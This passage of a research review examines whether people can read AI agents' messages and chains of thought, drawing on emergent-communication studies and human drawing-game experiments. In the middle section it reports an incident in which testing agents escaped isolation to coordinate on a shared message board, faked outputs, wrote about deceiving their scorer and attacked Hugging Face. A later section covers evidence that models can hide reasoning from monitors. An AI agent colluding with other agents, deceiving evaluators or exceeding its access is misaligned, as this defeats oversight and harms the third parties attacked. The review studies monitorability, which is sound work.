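To test this language reward, Guo and colleagues trained a smaller model with and without it, starting both versions from the same readable examples. Without the reward, the language of the model's reasoning gradually became more mixed, while with it the language stayed consistent. The reward made little difference to performance in maths and slightly worsened performance in coding.

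This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in this part of the evidence, and its result agrees with that of the translation game. A readable start was not enough to keep the model in one language, but continued pressure was. The downside was small. Sullivan and Koller cite this language-mixing penalty, but the maths result does little to support their argument.

The experiment provides less evidence about readability as a whole. The researchers rewarded and measured the share of words in the right language, so a string of unrelated English words would get a perfect score. They report no test of whether people could follow the reasoning.

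### Whether illegible reasoning does any work

According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found apparently nonsensical passages in otherwise valid reasoning, and removing them considerably reduced the models' performance. This seemed to suggest that the passages were a private code that helped the models but was useless to people, which would be much stranger than a mixture of two languages. Panfilov and colleagues (2026) also found text that people couldn't read in the reasoning of leading models.

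Part of Jose's evidence has not held up. R1 is an open model that many companies can run, and Jose had used one called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test through another company, Novita. R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o rated how illegible each chain of thought was.

| | Jose's run, through Targon | Repeat, through Novita |
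|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Share rated 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Nostalgebraist found nothing meaningfully illegible in the new reasoning. The model also made fewer errors on the questions where the original text had been worst, those with an average rating of at least 7 in Jose's run. On these, 48% of the answers in the repeat were wrong, compared with 78% of the original answers. The gibberish was therefore probably caused by a fault in how one company ran the model, rather than by a language the model had learned.

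Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose added that GPT-4o had probably overrated the illegibility of some reasoning that was merely hard to follow, but still thinks that the models made some use of the illegible text and that the results for Qwen, another family of models, may be less affected by the choice of company.

The removal test compares illegible text with no text, so it doesn't show whether the odd wording has any advantage over plain English. A model might do worse without a passage and still do better with a plain English version of it. In a separate test with 100 answers to each of 100 questions, Jose found very little overall relationship between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was correct. Legibility did correlate with correctness on some individual questions, positively for some and negatively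 for others.

A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a forum post about chains of thought, gives another example of strange text, quoting OpenAI's model o3 as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient code, since such a code would be unlikely to repeat a word, and suggests that o3's writing drifted because nothing rewarded it for staying humanlike. That is plausible, but a repeated word can carry information, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the text is an efficient code. All five words are English, so they would have received the full score under DeepSeek's language reward.

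Models can read some text that people can't. Sullivan and Koller describe work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text until people could no longer read it, with little loss for the models that read it afterwards. This involved no further training, so the models already had the ability.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) argues that developers should check whether weaker models can follow a stronger model's reasoning, partly because weaker models may have to monitor it. This is a sensible test of whether monitoring will work, but a good score doesn't mean that a person could follow the text. Studies that use models as stand-ins for human readers therefore have a problem.

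### What investigators could read on the agents' message board

The largest published collection of messages between agents comes from a security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face. Investigators from the evaluator METR and a colleague from Redwood Research examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, and METR published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

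The agents posted each message as the name of a new folder. The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", posted by an agent that had concluded its task was impossible.

| Part of the message | Meaning | What a newcomer would probably make of it |
|---|---|---|
| zz | Puts the message at the top of the list | Nothing |
| HELP | A request for help | The right meaning |
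| PHASEONE | Part of the name of the program under test, and later of the agent's own name | A stage in a project |
| ARV010841 | The flaw the agent had been told to use | A label of some kind |
| NO_CONSUMER | No other part of the program uses the output | Clear to some programmers at most |
| SEEK_IDEA | A request for suggestions | The right meaning |

The investigators themselves made the mistake in the third row, a real case of the problem that arises when "water" means fire. They initially thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase in one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

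Other English words took on special meanings. The agents' task was to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, and they believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained it. They called the scorer "causal" for this reason, and they called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the flag by a route the scorer would reject. A newcomer could tell that being poisoned was bad, but not what had happened to the agent. But words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, which the agents used to coordinate shared work, kept roughly their usual meanings.

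The board also has examples of agents copying existing signals, with different results for readability. METR suggests that the first agent may have got the idea for "zz" from a repository it had seen called "zzhacked". Copying those letters did not help human readers. Later, about five hours apart, two agents each set up a folder where others could leave them messages. One used the word MAILBOX and the other INBOX. METR believes that the second agent had the idea independently. Both agents borrowed their word from email, and most people could guess what either word meant. These are only two anecdotes, but they fit the conclusion from the gridworld that copying can pass on readability only if people already know the source.

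Unfamiliar conventions aren't always hard to work out. Many messages contain the letters OS followed by four digits. A message with "OS2113" announces a mailbox that an agent created at 21:13, so the digits presumably give the time. But working this out requires a record of when the mailbox was created, as well as the message.

Lack of context seems to have been a bigger obstacle than vocabulary. METR found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding material, yet other agents often seemed to understand them immediately. METR suggests this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks. If so, the agents would have had little reason to explain what their readers already knew. This resembles self-play, except that the messages mostly used human words.

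To understand the agents' messages, the investigators traced them back to the agents that had written and read them, and got much of the missing context from those agents' chains of thought. The published reasoning is terse and often drops small words, but much of it is easy enough to read. One agent, deciding how to pass on its work, wrote "We should share full notes compressed." METR paraphrased many other passages and marked where it was unsure what the agent had meant.

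Most of the entries on the board were fragments of files rather than messages in words. The fragments were generally in base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Nobody can read base64 by eye, but anyone with a decoder can recover the file. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, or 77%. Most of the others were corrupted or incomplete. The investigators ran or inspected far fewer files than they decoded. The agents had reused a code that people designed, but people still needed a decoder and an intact file to read it.

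The volume of messages was a further problem. The investigators had six days and relied heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, to read the material. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. A person could have read any one message closely, but people read only a small share of the messages.

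None of this shows why the agents wrote as they did. Reward training may have encouraged the shorthand, and OpenAI says agents had been using similar boards during training since May. Having to fit each message into a folder name would also have encouraged brevity, as telegrams did for people. The messages became public only because the agents attacked another company, and agents doing ordinary work may write more or less clearly.

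Shorthand also turns up in text meant for people. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." It means that only owners can merge. Programmers may know "land" in this sense, but other readers probably won't. Some users have responded by telling models to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English for technical documents. They are trying to make a model's language readable by imposing a human-designed one, but Sullivan and Koller mention this only in passing and report no test of whether it works.

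### Readable text that is false or incomplete

A reader can understand every word of a text and still be misled. At least 96 transcripts from the OpenAI incident contain results that agents had faked, mostly in small tests of whether they could. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". Messages could also mislead. One agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it hadn't intended, and agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages.

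The agents were more candid in their chains of thought, where they wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. METR saw no sign that they were interested in manipulating their own reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought.

Even without such training, a model's reasoning may come to hide bad behaviour. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that this can happen when training scores only the model's output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers can generalise and start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so the reward for the answer reinforces both. Fluent text can also carry information that most readers miss, as "Mike has a hat" did for the listener in Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment.

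A natural style can make this worse by inspiring confidence. R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun, because the readable examples R1 was trained on were in the first person. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such a style may lead users to trust the model too much. They say the style mainly reflects DeepSeek's choices and does not show that the model has humanlike intelligence.

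A model's written reasoning may also be readable and true but leave out most of the work the model did. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

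One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing out its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models tested earlier was problems that would take such a student an estimated six minutes.

In another test, the institute told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words. Because the models had explicit instructions, the test doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

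These results show a limit of any method that keeps human words. A model could use every word in its usual sense and still leave the decisive part of its reasoning unwritten. Prior-meaning accuracy would not detect the omission, because it covers only the words the model produces.

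## Experiments with human participants

Few of the experiments so far asked people to read the agents' messages. Psychologists have studied a similar problem with people as both senders and receivers. They ask participants to communicate without language, usually by drawing, and then show the drawings to someone who wasn't there. People can guess what a drawing of a theatre means because it looks like a theatre, but the participants can change it however they like as long as their partners still understand it.

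A guessable signal helps people start communicating. In *Collaborative meaning-making* (Kouwenhoven, 2025), 23 pairs of people played a game that gave them no conventional way to communicate. Only 11 pairs worked out a reliable code, by agreeing on one convention and building on it. In a drawing game with a different task, pairs got 81% of items right in their first game.

### Partners and onlookers

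That game comes from *Understanding Interactive Graphical Communication* (Fay, Garrod and colleagues, 2003). As in Pictionary, one person sketched items from a list, without speech or letters, and a partner tried to identify them. The list had 16 items, many of them easy to confuse, such as theatre, drama and soap opera. Pairs played six games with the same list, each using 12 of the items, and swapped roles after each game.

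Twelve pairs stood side by side at a whiteboard. In another 16 pairs, the partners worked on opposite sides of a barrier and exchanged finished drawings. Twelve more people drew alone for a partner they believed would see the drawings later.

The pairs' drawings became simpler and more alike, while those of the people working alone became more complex. Repetition alone therefore doesn't turn a picture into a symbol. *Can iterated learning explain the emergence of graphical symbols?* reports that drawings also didn't become systematically simpler when each participant learned from the previous person's drawings without interacting. People seem to need feedback to tell which details they can leave out.

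Fay and colleagues then showed early and late drawings to 16 people who had not played. They chose from all 16 items, so guessing would have been right about 6% of the time.

| | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 81% | 95% |
| Onlookers | 70% | 68% |

The onlookers were at a disadvantage because they saw only finished drawings, out of context, while a partner could draw something in reply. But that disadvantage was the same for early and late drawings, so it can't easily explain why the gap between onlookers and partners grew from 11 to 27 percentage points.

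The small drop in the onlookers' average came from the side-by-side pairs, whose drawings became harder for onlookers to identify. Partners separated by a barrier became about as good at understanding each other as the side-by-side partners, but onlookers could identify their late drawings as well as their early ones. Partners can evidently get better at communicating with a code without making it harder for outsiders to understand.

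In a later series of experiments, reported in *Foundations of representation* (2007), Garrod, Fay and colleagues confirmed that simplification requires feedback and that people outside the interaction are worse at identifying the simplified signs. *Cognitive mechanisms for inferring the meaning of novel signals during symbolisation* explains the change as a transfer of information from the drawing to the person looking at it. Partners at first understand a drawing from what they see, but later from what they remember of earlier rounds, which an onlooker doesn't know.

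The same thing happens when people use ordinary English. Garrod's *Interaction and communication* gives an example from an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly identified abstract shapes. One speaker began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", and by the fourth game said only "the ice skater". These words still have their dictionary meanings, but someone who missed the first description would have trouble picking out the shape. In experiments like this, overhearers consistently understand less than the people taking part. So human words can become harder for outsiders to follow even when people use them, much as "Mike has a hat" did among Lazaridou and colleagues' agents.

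### What happens when newcomers join

The people in those games stayed the same throughout. Caldwell and Smith (2012), in *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties*, replaced participants one at a time. Each of their 16 chains had ten people, four of whom played at a time. One used a black pen to make drawings that represented colours, and the other three tried to guess the colours. The list had six target colours, including purple and brown, and a few others to make it less predictable.

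After each round, the drawer left, the longest-serving guesser became the new drawer, and a newcomer joined. Nobody taught the newcomers the signs, but they could see the others' answers and find out which were correct.

In one chain, the first person conveyed "purple" by drawing Tinky Winky, a purple children's television character with a distinctive shape on his head. The second person kept that shape, but the third left it out. Later drawings were highly abstract. The fifth and sixth people to draw had never seen the original and were copying a sign that had worked, quite possibly without knowing why it meant purple. Caldwell and Smith note that this case was unusually clear, and that most late drawings still showed some trace of the original idea.

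In the seventh round, all three guessers wrote down their answers privately. The longest-serving guessers had already watched two full rounds, in which each target colour came up once. Thirteen of these 16 people identified all three of their own group's drawings, and the other three made one mistake each (94% correct overall). Newcomers got about half right, as did people who saw another chain's drawings, even if they had plenty of experience with their own chain's.

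Half is far better than the 9% expected from blind guessing among the game's eleven colours. But outsiders found drawings from the third round no easier to read than those from the seventh, so any loss of readability probably happened very early.

However, the code was easy to learn. After two rounds of watching others use it with the answers visible, people went from getting about half right to getting nearly all right. An outsider who sees both the signals and what they refer to is much better placed to understand the code than one who sees only the signals.

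### Whose understanding matters

A newcomer joined the group in every round, but drawers didn't need to make their drawings readable to the newcomer, because the group needed only one correct answer and anyone could give it. In rounds three to six, the guessers who had been in the group longest gave 63% of the correct answers and the newcomers gave 5%.

The scoring made this worthwhile. Groups competed to finish fastest, and each wrong guess added 30 seconds. Suppose a recognisable drawing takes 10 seconds and an abbreviated one takes 5. (These times are invented, but the other figures are close to those in the experiment.) Everyone identifies the recognisable drawing 94% of the time. Experienced guessers do equally well with the abbreviated one, but newcomers identify it only 50% of the time.

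If newcomers give a share w of the answers, the abbreviated drawing saves 5 seconds but adds an average of

(0.94 − 0.50) × 30 × w = 13.2w

seconds in penalties. It is the better choice unless w is greater than 5/13.2, or about 38%. With newcomers giving 5% of the answers, the extra penalty is less than a second.

Caldwell and Smith seem to have expected drawers to adapt if newcomers' answers counted. In the final round, when newcomers had to answer, the researchers told everyone that wrong guesses would carry no penalty, so that the drawers would draw as before.

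Granito, Tehrani and colleagues, in *Style of pictorial representation is shaped by intergroup contact*, tested what happens when outsiders do have to understand the drawings. They divided 54 students into six groups of nine and gave them words such as "fame", "glory" and "trap" to draw. Two groups played under each of three arrangements.

- **Isolation:** the nine people split into threes, and each three played only among themselves.
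- **Contact:** the threes alternated between playing at home and playing with one member of each of the other threes.
- **One large group:** all nine stayed together, with one person drawing, one guessing and seven watching.

Afterwards, each student drew every word once more, as they would for their home group. The researchers then asked 180 people online to match these drawings to the twelve possible words. The researchers estimated that people were 38 percentage points more likely to match a drawing correctly if it came from a contact group than if it came from an isolated group of three, with a range of 27 to 47 points. The advantage over the large groups was 42 points.

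The students in the contact groups at first developed abbreviated signs like everyone else. When these failed with students from other groups of three, they returned to recognisable pictures. After their first visits they went back to using private signs within their own three, but later they used the recognisable pictures there too. Granito and colleagues suggest that this is because one set of signs is easier to remember than two. They also describe a 2007 experiment by Healey and colleagues in which pairs with no shared history similarly returned to recognisable pictures.

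The contact groups' drawings therefore remained readable to people who had never met the players, even though the players had only needed a few acquaintances to understand them. This is the most encouraging result in the drawing experiments for anyone who wants a code that strangers can read. Each arrangement had only two groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a second analysis that allowed for differences between groups gave nearly the same result.

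The number of people who use a code may also matter. Fay and Ellison (2013), in *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations*, used drawings from an earlier experiment in which some people always played with the same partner and others played in groups of eight, changing partners every six games. They showed early or late drawings to 78 people who hadn't played, and who had to keep trying until they identified each drawing correctly three times in a row.

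| Source of the drawings | Average attempts, early drawings | Average attempts, late drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 3.61 | 4.34 |
| Groups of eight | 3.50 | 3.88 |

Beyond the minimum of three attempts, learners needed 1.34 more for the pairs' late drawings and 0.88 more for the groups'. The groups' late drawings were also easier to identify at first sight than the pairs', though still harder than the early ones.

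The late drawings by groups and by fixed pairs were about equally simple. One group of eight ended up using a sketch of a bone for "museum", while a fixed pair used a line and two circles for "theatre". The bone gives a stranger a hint of the meaning and takes hardly any longer to draw. So the pressure to be brief doesn't necessarily conflict with readability. Fay and Ellison think that larger groups produce more competing signs, and that people tend to adopt the ones that are both simple and recognisable.

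Granito and colleagues' large groups don't fit this explanation, since groups of nine produced drawings as opaque as those of isolated groups of three. This may be because all nine people watched every drawing, whereas members of the groups of eight kept meeting partners who had missed their earlier games. If so, the number of users matters less than how often someone has to understand a sign without knowing its history.

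### Drawings that keep their resemblance

In *Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning*, Hawkins, Sano and colleagues (2023) argue that drawings don't inevitably become arbitrary. In their experiment, one person drew an object and another picked it out from four similar ones. Over eight rounds, accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, the average response time fell from 12.2 to 6.8 seconds, and people drew with fewer strokes.

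Part of the improvement came from general practice. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points for objects that people drew only at the beginning and end, compared with 14.5 points for objects they drew throughout. The rest came from repeatedly communicating about the same object.

Different pairs' drawings of the same object grew less alike, which suggests that each pair was developing its own convention. But the drawings kept the features that best distinguished the object from the alternatives. For example, one would expect even a very sparse drawing of a bird with an unusually long beak to include the beak. Pairs can therefore simplify their drawings differently while still making them resemble the object.

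What people had to draw may explain why these drawings kept their resemblance when the Tinky Winky drawings for "purple" did not. Purple has no shape, so a person with a black pen has to draw something associated with it. Once the others know that this drawing means purple, Tinky Winky's features are no longer needed. In the experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, both people could see the objects, and leaving out a distinguishing feature made the drawing fit the wrong object too, so people had a reason to preserve the resemblance. Codes for visible things may therefore stay readable longer than codes for plans or reasons, which have no appearance.

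### Agents that learn to draw

Artificial agents can play drawing games too, and people can try to read their drawings. In *Learning to Draw*, Mihai and Hare (2021) trained one agent to draw a photograph using 20 straight black lines and another to pick the photograph out of a set. Both agents processed images with a neural network already trained to recognise objects in photographs.

In the first version, the agents learned only from the game. Training reduced a loss

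l<sub>game</sub> = Σ max(0, 1 − x<sub>y</sub> + x<sub>j</sub>),

where x<sub>y</sub> is the score the second agent gives to the correct photograph, x<sub>j</sub> is its score for a wrong one, and the sum covers all the wrong ones. The loss reaches zero when the correct photograph leads every other by at least one point. How the drawing looks to a person has no effect on it.

In the second version, Mihai and Hare added a "perceptual loss". They passed the photograph and the drawing through the image network, compared the two at five stages, and penalised the agent for differences. The early stages respond to fine visual detail and the later ones to larger structures. When the researchers used only one of the first two stages, the drawings were unrecognisable. The later stages contributed most to making the drawings understandable.

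Six people then took the place of the second agent. Each saw 30 drawings from each of five trained agents, with no opportunity to learn the code. For each drawing they chose from ten photographs, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Training | Lines | Agents choose the right photograph | People choose the right photograph | People choose the right kind of thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
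| Game only | 20 | 100% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Game and perceptual loss | 20 | 93.3% | 38.3% | 55.6% |
| Game and perceptual loss | 50 | 100% | 37.2% | 47.8% |
| Both, with ten different kinds of thing | 20 | 83.3% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Both, with ten different kinds of thing | 50 | 90.0% | 38.9% | 38.9% |

Agents trained on the game alone matched every drawing to the right photograph, but people did no better than guessing. Adding the perceptual loss made people much more accurate, though they still chose the wrong photograph more than 60% of the time. With this loss, the agents made only two errors in 30 when drawings had 20 lines, and none when they had 50.

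If people either understood a drawing or guessed, they understood about 31% of the drawings in the second row, since (0.383 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.31. The same calculation gives 36% for Lazaridou and colleagues' test with words, where people chose between two photographs and were right 68% of the time. In these two small tests, recognisable drawings were not clearly more readable than borrowed names.

Both versions of the agents started with the same human influence, because their image network had learned from photographs that people had labelled. This did not make the drawings readable when the agents trained on the game alone. Adding the perceptual loss made them readable, because it penalised unrecognisable drawings throughout training. It should also discourage agents from swapping meanings, such as drawing a ship to mean an aeroplane, because that drawing wouldn't look much like a photograph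 of an aeroplane.

However, a drawing can look like the photograph and still be hard to identify. Mihai and Hare found that the agents' drawings of animals and birds remained hard to recognise. In *Emergent Visual Communication*, Mihai (2022) later studied other perceptual losses with human evaluation and again concluded that constraints of this kind can make drawings interpretable.

Other researchers have wanted agents' drawings to become abstract. *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game* (2021) examines how sketches turn into symbols as two cooperating agents use them, and contrasts this aim with Mihai and Hare's focus on keeping drawings interpretable. Whether agents' pictures become symbols therefore depends partly on what the designers reward.

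### People and language models developing a code together

In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) paired people with a language model, Llama 3 70B, whereas in the experiments described above, either people communicated with people or agents trained with agents. They compared 15 human-model pairs with 15 pairs of people and 15 simulations in which the model played both parts.

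All of them started with the same kind of invented vocabulary. The 27 things to name were combinations of three shapes, three colours and three amounts. The researchers made up words such as "watopo" and "pikuku" and taught each participant the words for 15 combinations. Participants then played a game in which a speaker typed a word and a listener chose among four pictures. The partners switched roles throughout four rounds of 30 turns, then separately named all 27 combinations, including the 12 they had not studied.

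The people had to remember the words, while the model had a list of them in its prompt. During the game, the researchers updated the list whenever the model produced a new word, and marked whether the last attempt to communicate about each picture had succeeded. They did not train the model further.

Human pairs understood each other 52% of the time in the first round and 80% in the last, compared with 25% expected by chance. Mixed pairs of a human and a model reached 66%. Model-only pairs coordinated in the first round and did not improve after that, but they still finished ahead of the mixed pairs. The researchers told all the human participants that their partner was human, and 9 of the 15 who played with the model believed it.

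Human pairs used shorter and more varied words than model-only pairs, which more often used the same word for several pictures. On average, 84% of the names that human pairs produced at the end were distinct (about 23 names for 27 pictures), compared with 62% (about 17 names) for model-only pairs. Mixed pairs' codes were closer to those of human pairs in the length and variety of their words and in how freely they ordered the parts. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner.

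A human-like code in this sense isn't necessarily readable. Short, varied nonsense words mean no more to a stranger than long, repetitive ones, and nobody outside the pairs tried to read them. Having more distinct names does help a reader who has a glossary, because a word that stands for two pictures is still ambiguous after the reader looks it up. Involving a person may therefore make a code easier to translate but no easier to guess.

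The human pairs quickly replaced most of the words they had been taught, keeping only fragments. This is weak evidence that people abandon a code they inherit, because the participants had never properly learned many of those words. In a test before the game, they gave exactly the right name for only 10.4% of the pictures and recognised the right answer 47% of the time.

The starting words were also nonsense, so they had no prior human meaning to lose. The experiment tests whether a given code survives and how a human partner influences it. People who start with "water" and "fire" might keep those words much longer, since they already use them outside the game.

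Signals in these codes sometimes came to resemble their meanings, even though the researchers had started without any resemblance. Some people showed the number of shapes by repeating part of a word, so that "pufepufe" meant two green shapes. A stranger couldn't guess that "pufe" referred to green, but might well work out the doubling from an example or two. Codes that gave similar names to similar pictures led to better communication and carried over more consistently to new pictures, whether people or models had shaped the codes.

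Kouwenhoven's thesis also covers agents that learned to communicate about photographs by reinforcement learning. As they trained, their internal representations grew more like each other's and less like the images, and they could even communicate about pictures of random noise. Comparing these agents with the mixed pairs doesn't show that the human partner made the mixed pairs' codes more human-like, because the photograph agents also lacked a language model's experience of human text. The simulations with two copies of the language model are a better comparison, because only the partner changed.

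Even there, the human and model partners also differed in what they could look up. The people had to rely on memory, whereas the model could consult its list at every turn, except the entry for the picture in question. A code that overloaded the person's memory would have failed, however well it suited the model. The person, who had less information available, may therefore have set the limits of the code, as the outsiders did in Granito and colleagues' contact groups.

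## What to measure, and a test that would decide the question

The people in the drawing games did not find out whether outsiders could read their signs until outsiders tried. Researchers who train artificial agents usually rely on measures calculated from the agents alone, and all of these can be high even when nobody but the agents could understand the code.

### Agents that succeed without agreeing

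Task success can hide disagreement between the agents. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues had two agents take turns as speaker and listener in a game with two states and two actions. After each round, both agents learned whether the listener's action had been right, but the speaker never saw which action it was. The researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds per run. By the end, the pairs were earning the maximum reward, but the listener's action matched what the speaker would have done on hearing the same signal in only 49% of rounds.

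Suppose the agents should open a switch when a light is red and close it when the light is green. Agent A sends "zop" for red, and agent B opens the switch on hearing it. When they trade roles, B sends "zop" for green, and A closes the switch. Each direction works perfectly, but A would close the switch if it heard the signal it sends for red. The pair has two one-way codes that happen to use the same symbols. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, describes such use as asymmetric and doesn't count it as a common language.

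After a third agent joined and the groups played another 10,000 rounds, they earned only 80% of the maximum reward on average. Pairs that had shared a code before the third agent arrived did well again, but most pairs that had used a separate code for each direction did not.

Groups that started with three agents, all playing with one another, avoided the problem. Their agents used signals the same way 98% of the time, and they coped easily with a fourth agent. This makes sense because C listens to both A and B, so A and B have to send signals the same way. A also has to understand B, so A must interpret signals the way B sends them, which is also how A sends them. The same is true of B and C. In a pair, nothing requires A to interpret signals the way it sends them.

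This reasoning suggests that who talks to whom matters more than the number of agents, and two further experiments support this. When the researchers kept two of three agents apart during training, misunderstandings returned in half of the rounds, and the group reached only 71% of the maximum reward after the two could meet. Four agents split into two pairs, with each agent playing only with members of the other pair, did no better.

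Even when agents agree on a code, a person may not be able to read it, because three agents can agree on any of the 120 codes in the five-state game. The result matters for readability because a human reader is also a newcomer. Someone who has worked successfully with one agent for months may still misunderstand its signals, and may discover this only when a different agent sends them.

### Tidy codes that nobody can read

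Purity and topographic similarity measure how well a code is organised. Here are two codes for the same four objects.

| Object | Invented code | English with the words swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | ka lo | blue square |
| Red square | ka mi | blue triangle |
| Blue triangle | tu lo | red square |
| Blue square | tu mi | red triangle |

In both codes, objects that differ in one property get messages that differ in one word, and objects that differ in both properties get messages that differ in both words. Topographic similarity is therefore 1, the highest possible value. Sorting the objects by the first word of their messages separates them by colour, so purity for colour is 100%. But a newcomer can only guess at the invented code, and will pick the wrong object every time with the swapped code.

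Topographic similarity can also be low for a code that everyone can read. In English, for example, a dog is more like a wolf than like a log, but the word "dog" is one letter away from "log", while "wolf" is three changes away from both. If the distance in meaning is 1 between the two animals and 2 between either animal and the log, the correlation is −0.5. Ordinary words with similar meanings mostly don't look alike, so agents that borrowed them might well score worse on this measure than agents with a systematic private code.

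Topographic similarity doesn't track task success reliably either. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont report listeners that picked the right photograph about 95% of the time from messages with almost no topographic similarity. Similarity was higher with simple drawings of shapes, but listeners were right at most 36% of the time. *Emergent Communication* (2022), a study of overfitting in signalling games, found that agents in image games could improve on new images without a matching rise in topographic similarity. *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022) points out that researchers calculate both task success and topographic similarity inside the game, which leaves open whether the language is useful outside it.

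### Messages that change nothing

A message can also be informative even when no communication takes place. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on games in which each player's payoff depended on both players' choices. The payoffs changed at random every round, and the agents could exchange messages before choosing. The researchers calculated the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, which is zero if the message gives no clue to the action. In games with two actions, it was 0.20, so someone who intercepted the messages could have used them to predict the sender's next action.

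The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before delivery. The mutual information for the agents' original messages was again 0.20, because a single neural network chose both the actions and the messages. When a separate network produced the messages, the mutual information fell to 0.03.

To find out whether messages matter, Lowe and colleagues propose measuring their causal influence. One holds the situation fixed, gives the listener each possible message in turn, and records how the probability of each action changes. In symbols, the influence is

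Σ p(a, m) ln [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

where m is the message, a is the listener's action, and the probabilities all refer to one situation. If "water" and "fire" are equally likely and the listener always goes where the word tells it to, the influence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the listener ignores the words, it is zero. In the trained agents, changing the message made practically no difference in 89% of the games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight. The players' interests coincided only in part, which gave them less reason to listen than cooperating agents have.

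Any agent trained to describe what it sees in human words could produce flawless English that its partner ignores while the two coordinate in some other way. People would understand every message without learning how the agents work together.

For human words, one can ask not only whether the listener reacts but whether it reacts in the English sense. The payoff formula for the five-state game gave prior-meaning accuracy when a person's dictionary D took the place of the listener's rule Q. If D takes the place of the speaker's rule P instead, the sum becomes

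(1/n) Σ d<sub>ij</sub> q<sub>ji</sub>,

which is the share of English words that lead the listener to the right action. A pair with two one-way codes might score 100% on one of these sums and zero on the other.

The test should replace messages with other messages rather than remove them. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail when its usual input disappears, even if that input contained nothing useful.

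### Decoding an arbitrary code afterwards

Instead of having agents copy human signals, researchers can let them invent whatever code suits them and work out a dictionary later.

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) treats two messages as having the same meaning if a listener would draw the same conclusions about the speaker's situation from either one. To translate an agent's message, the method estimates what a listener would believe after hearing it, and after hearing each phrase that people used in the same game. It then picks the phrase with the smallest KL divergence between the two sets of beliefs.

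For example, suppose agents that send "zop" are near water 90% of the time and near fire 10%. Suppose people who say "water" are near water 95% of the time and near fire 5%, and people who say "fire" are near fire 95% of the time and near water 5%. The divergence between "zop" and "water" is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.95) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05), or about 0.02. Between "zop" and "fire" it is about 2.38, so the translation is "water", the word with the smaller divergence.

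One could instead match messages by the actions they cause, but this can mislead people. If agents run away from both snakes and fires, such a translator might render the signal for a snake as "fire", and the listener would act correctly but believe something false. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs for this reason. They also proved that if the average divergence is at most D and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a listener who acts sensibly on the translation loses at most √(2D) in reward. This bound is rather loose. It allows a loss of 0.2 when D is 0.02, and a loss of 1, the largest possible, when D is 0.5.

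The method worked well when agents named colours, but much less well in a game where two drivers who couldn't see each other had to avoid a collision. In that game, a simulated human listener read a translated message and chose which of two situations the agent had been in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 77% for messages written by people and 50% for guessing. The simulated listener agreed with real people in 77% of cases, so the 57% is an estimate of how well people would do. The method also needs records of people playing the same game, and the researchers collected nearly 400 games for this one.

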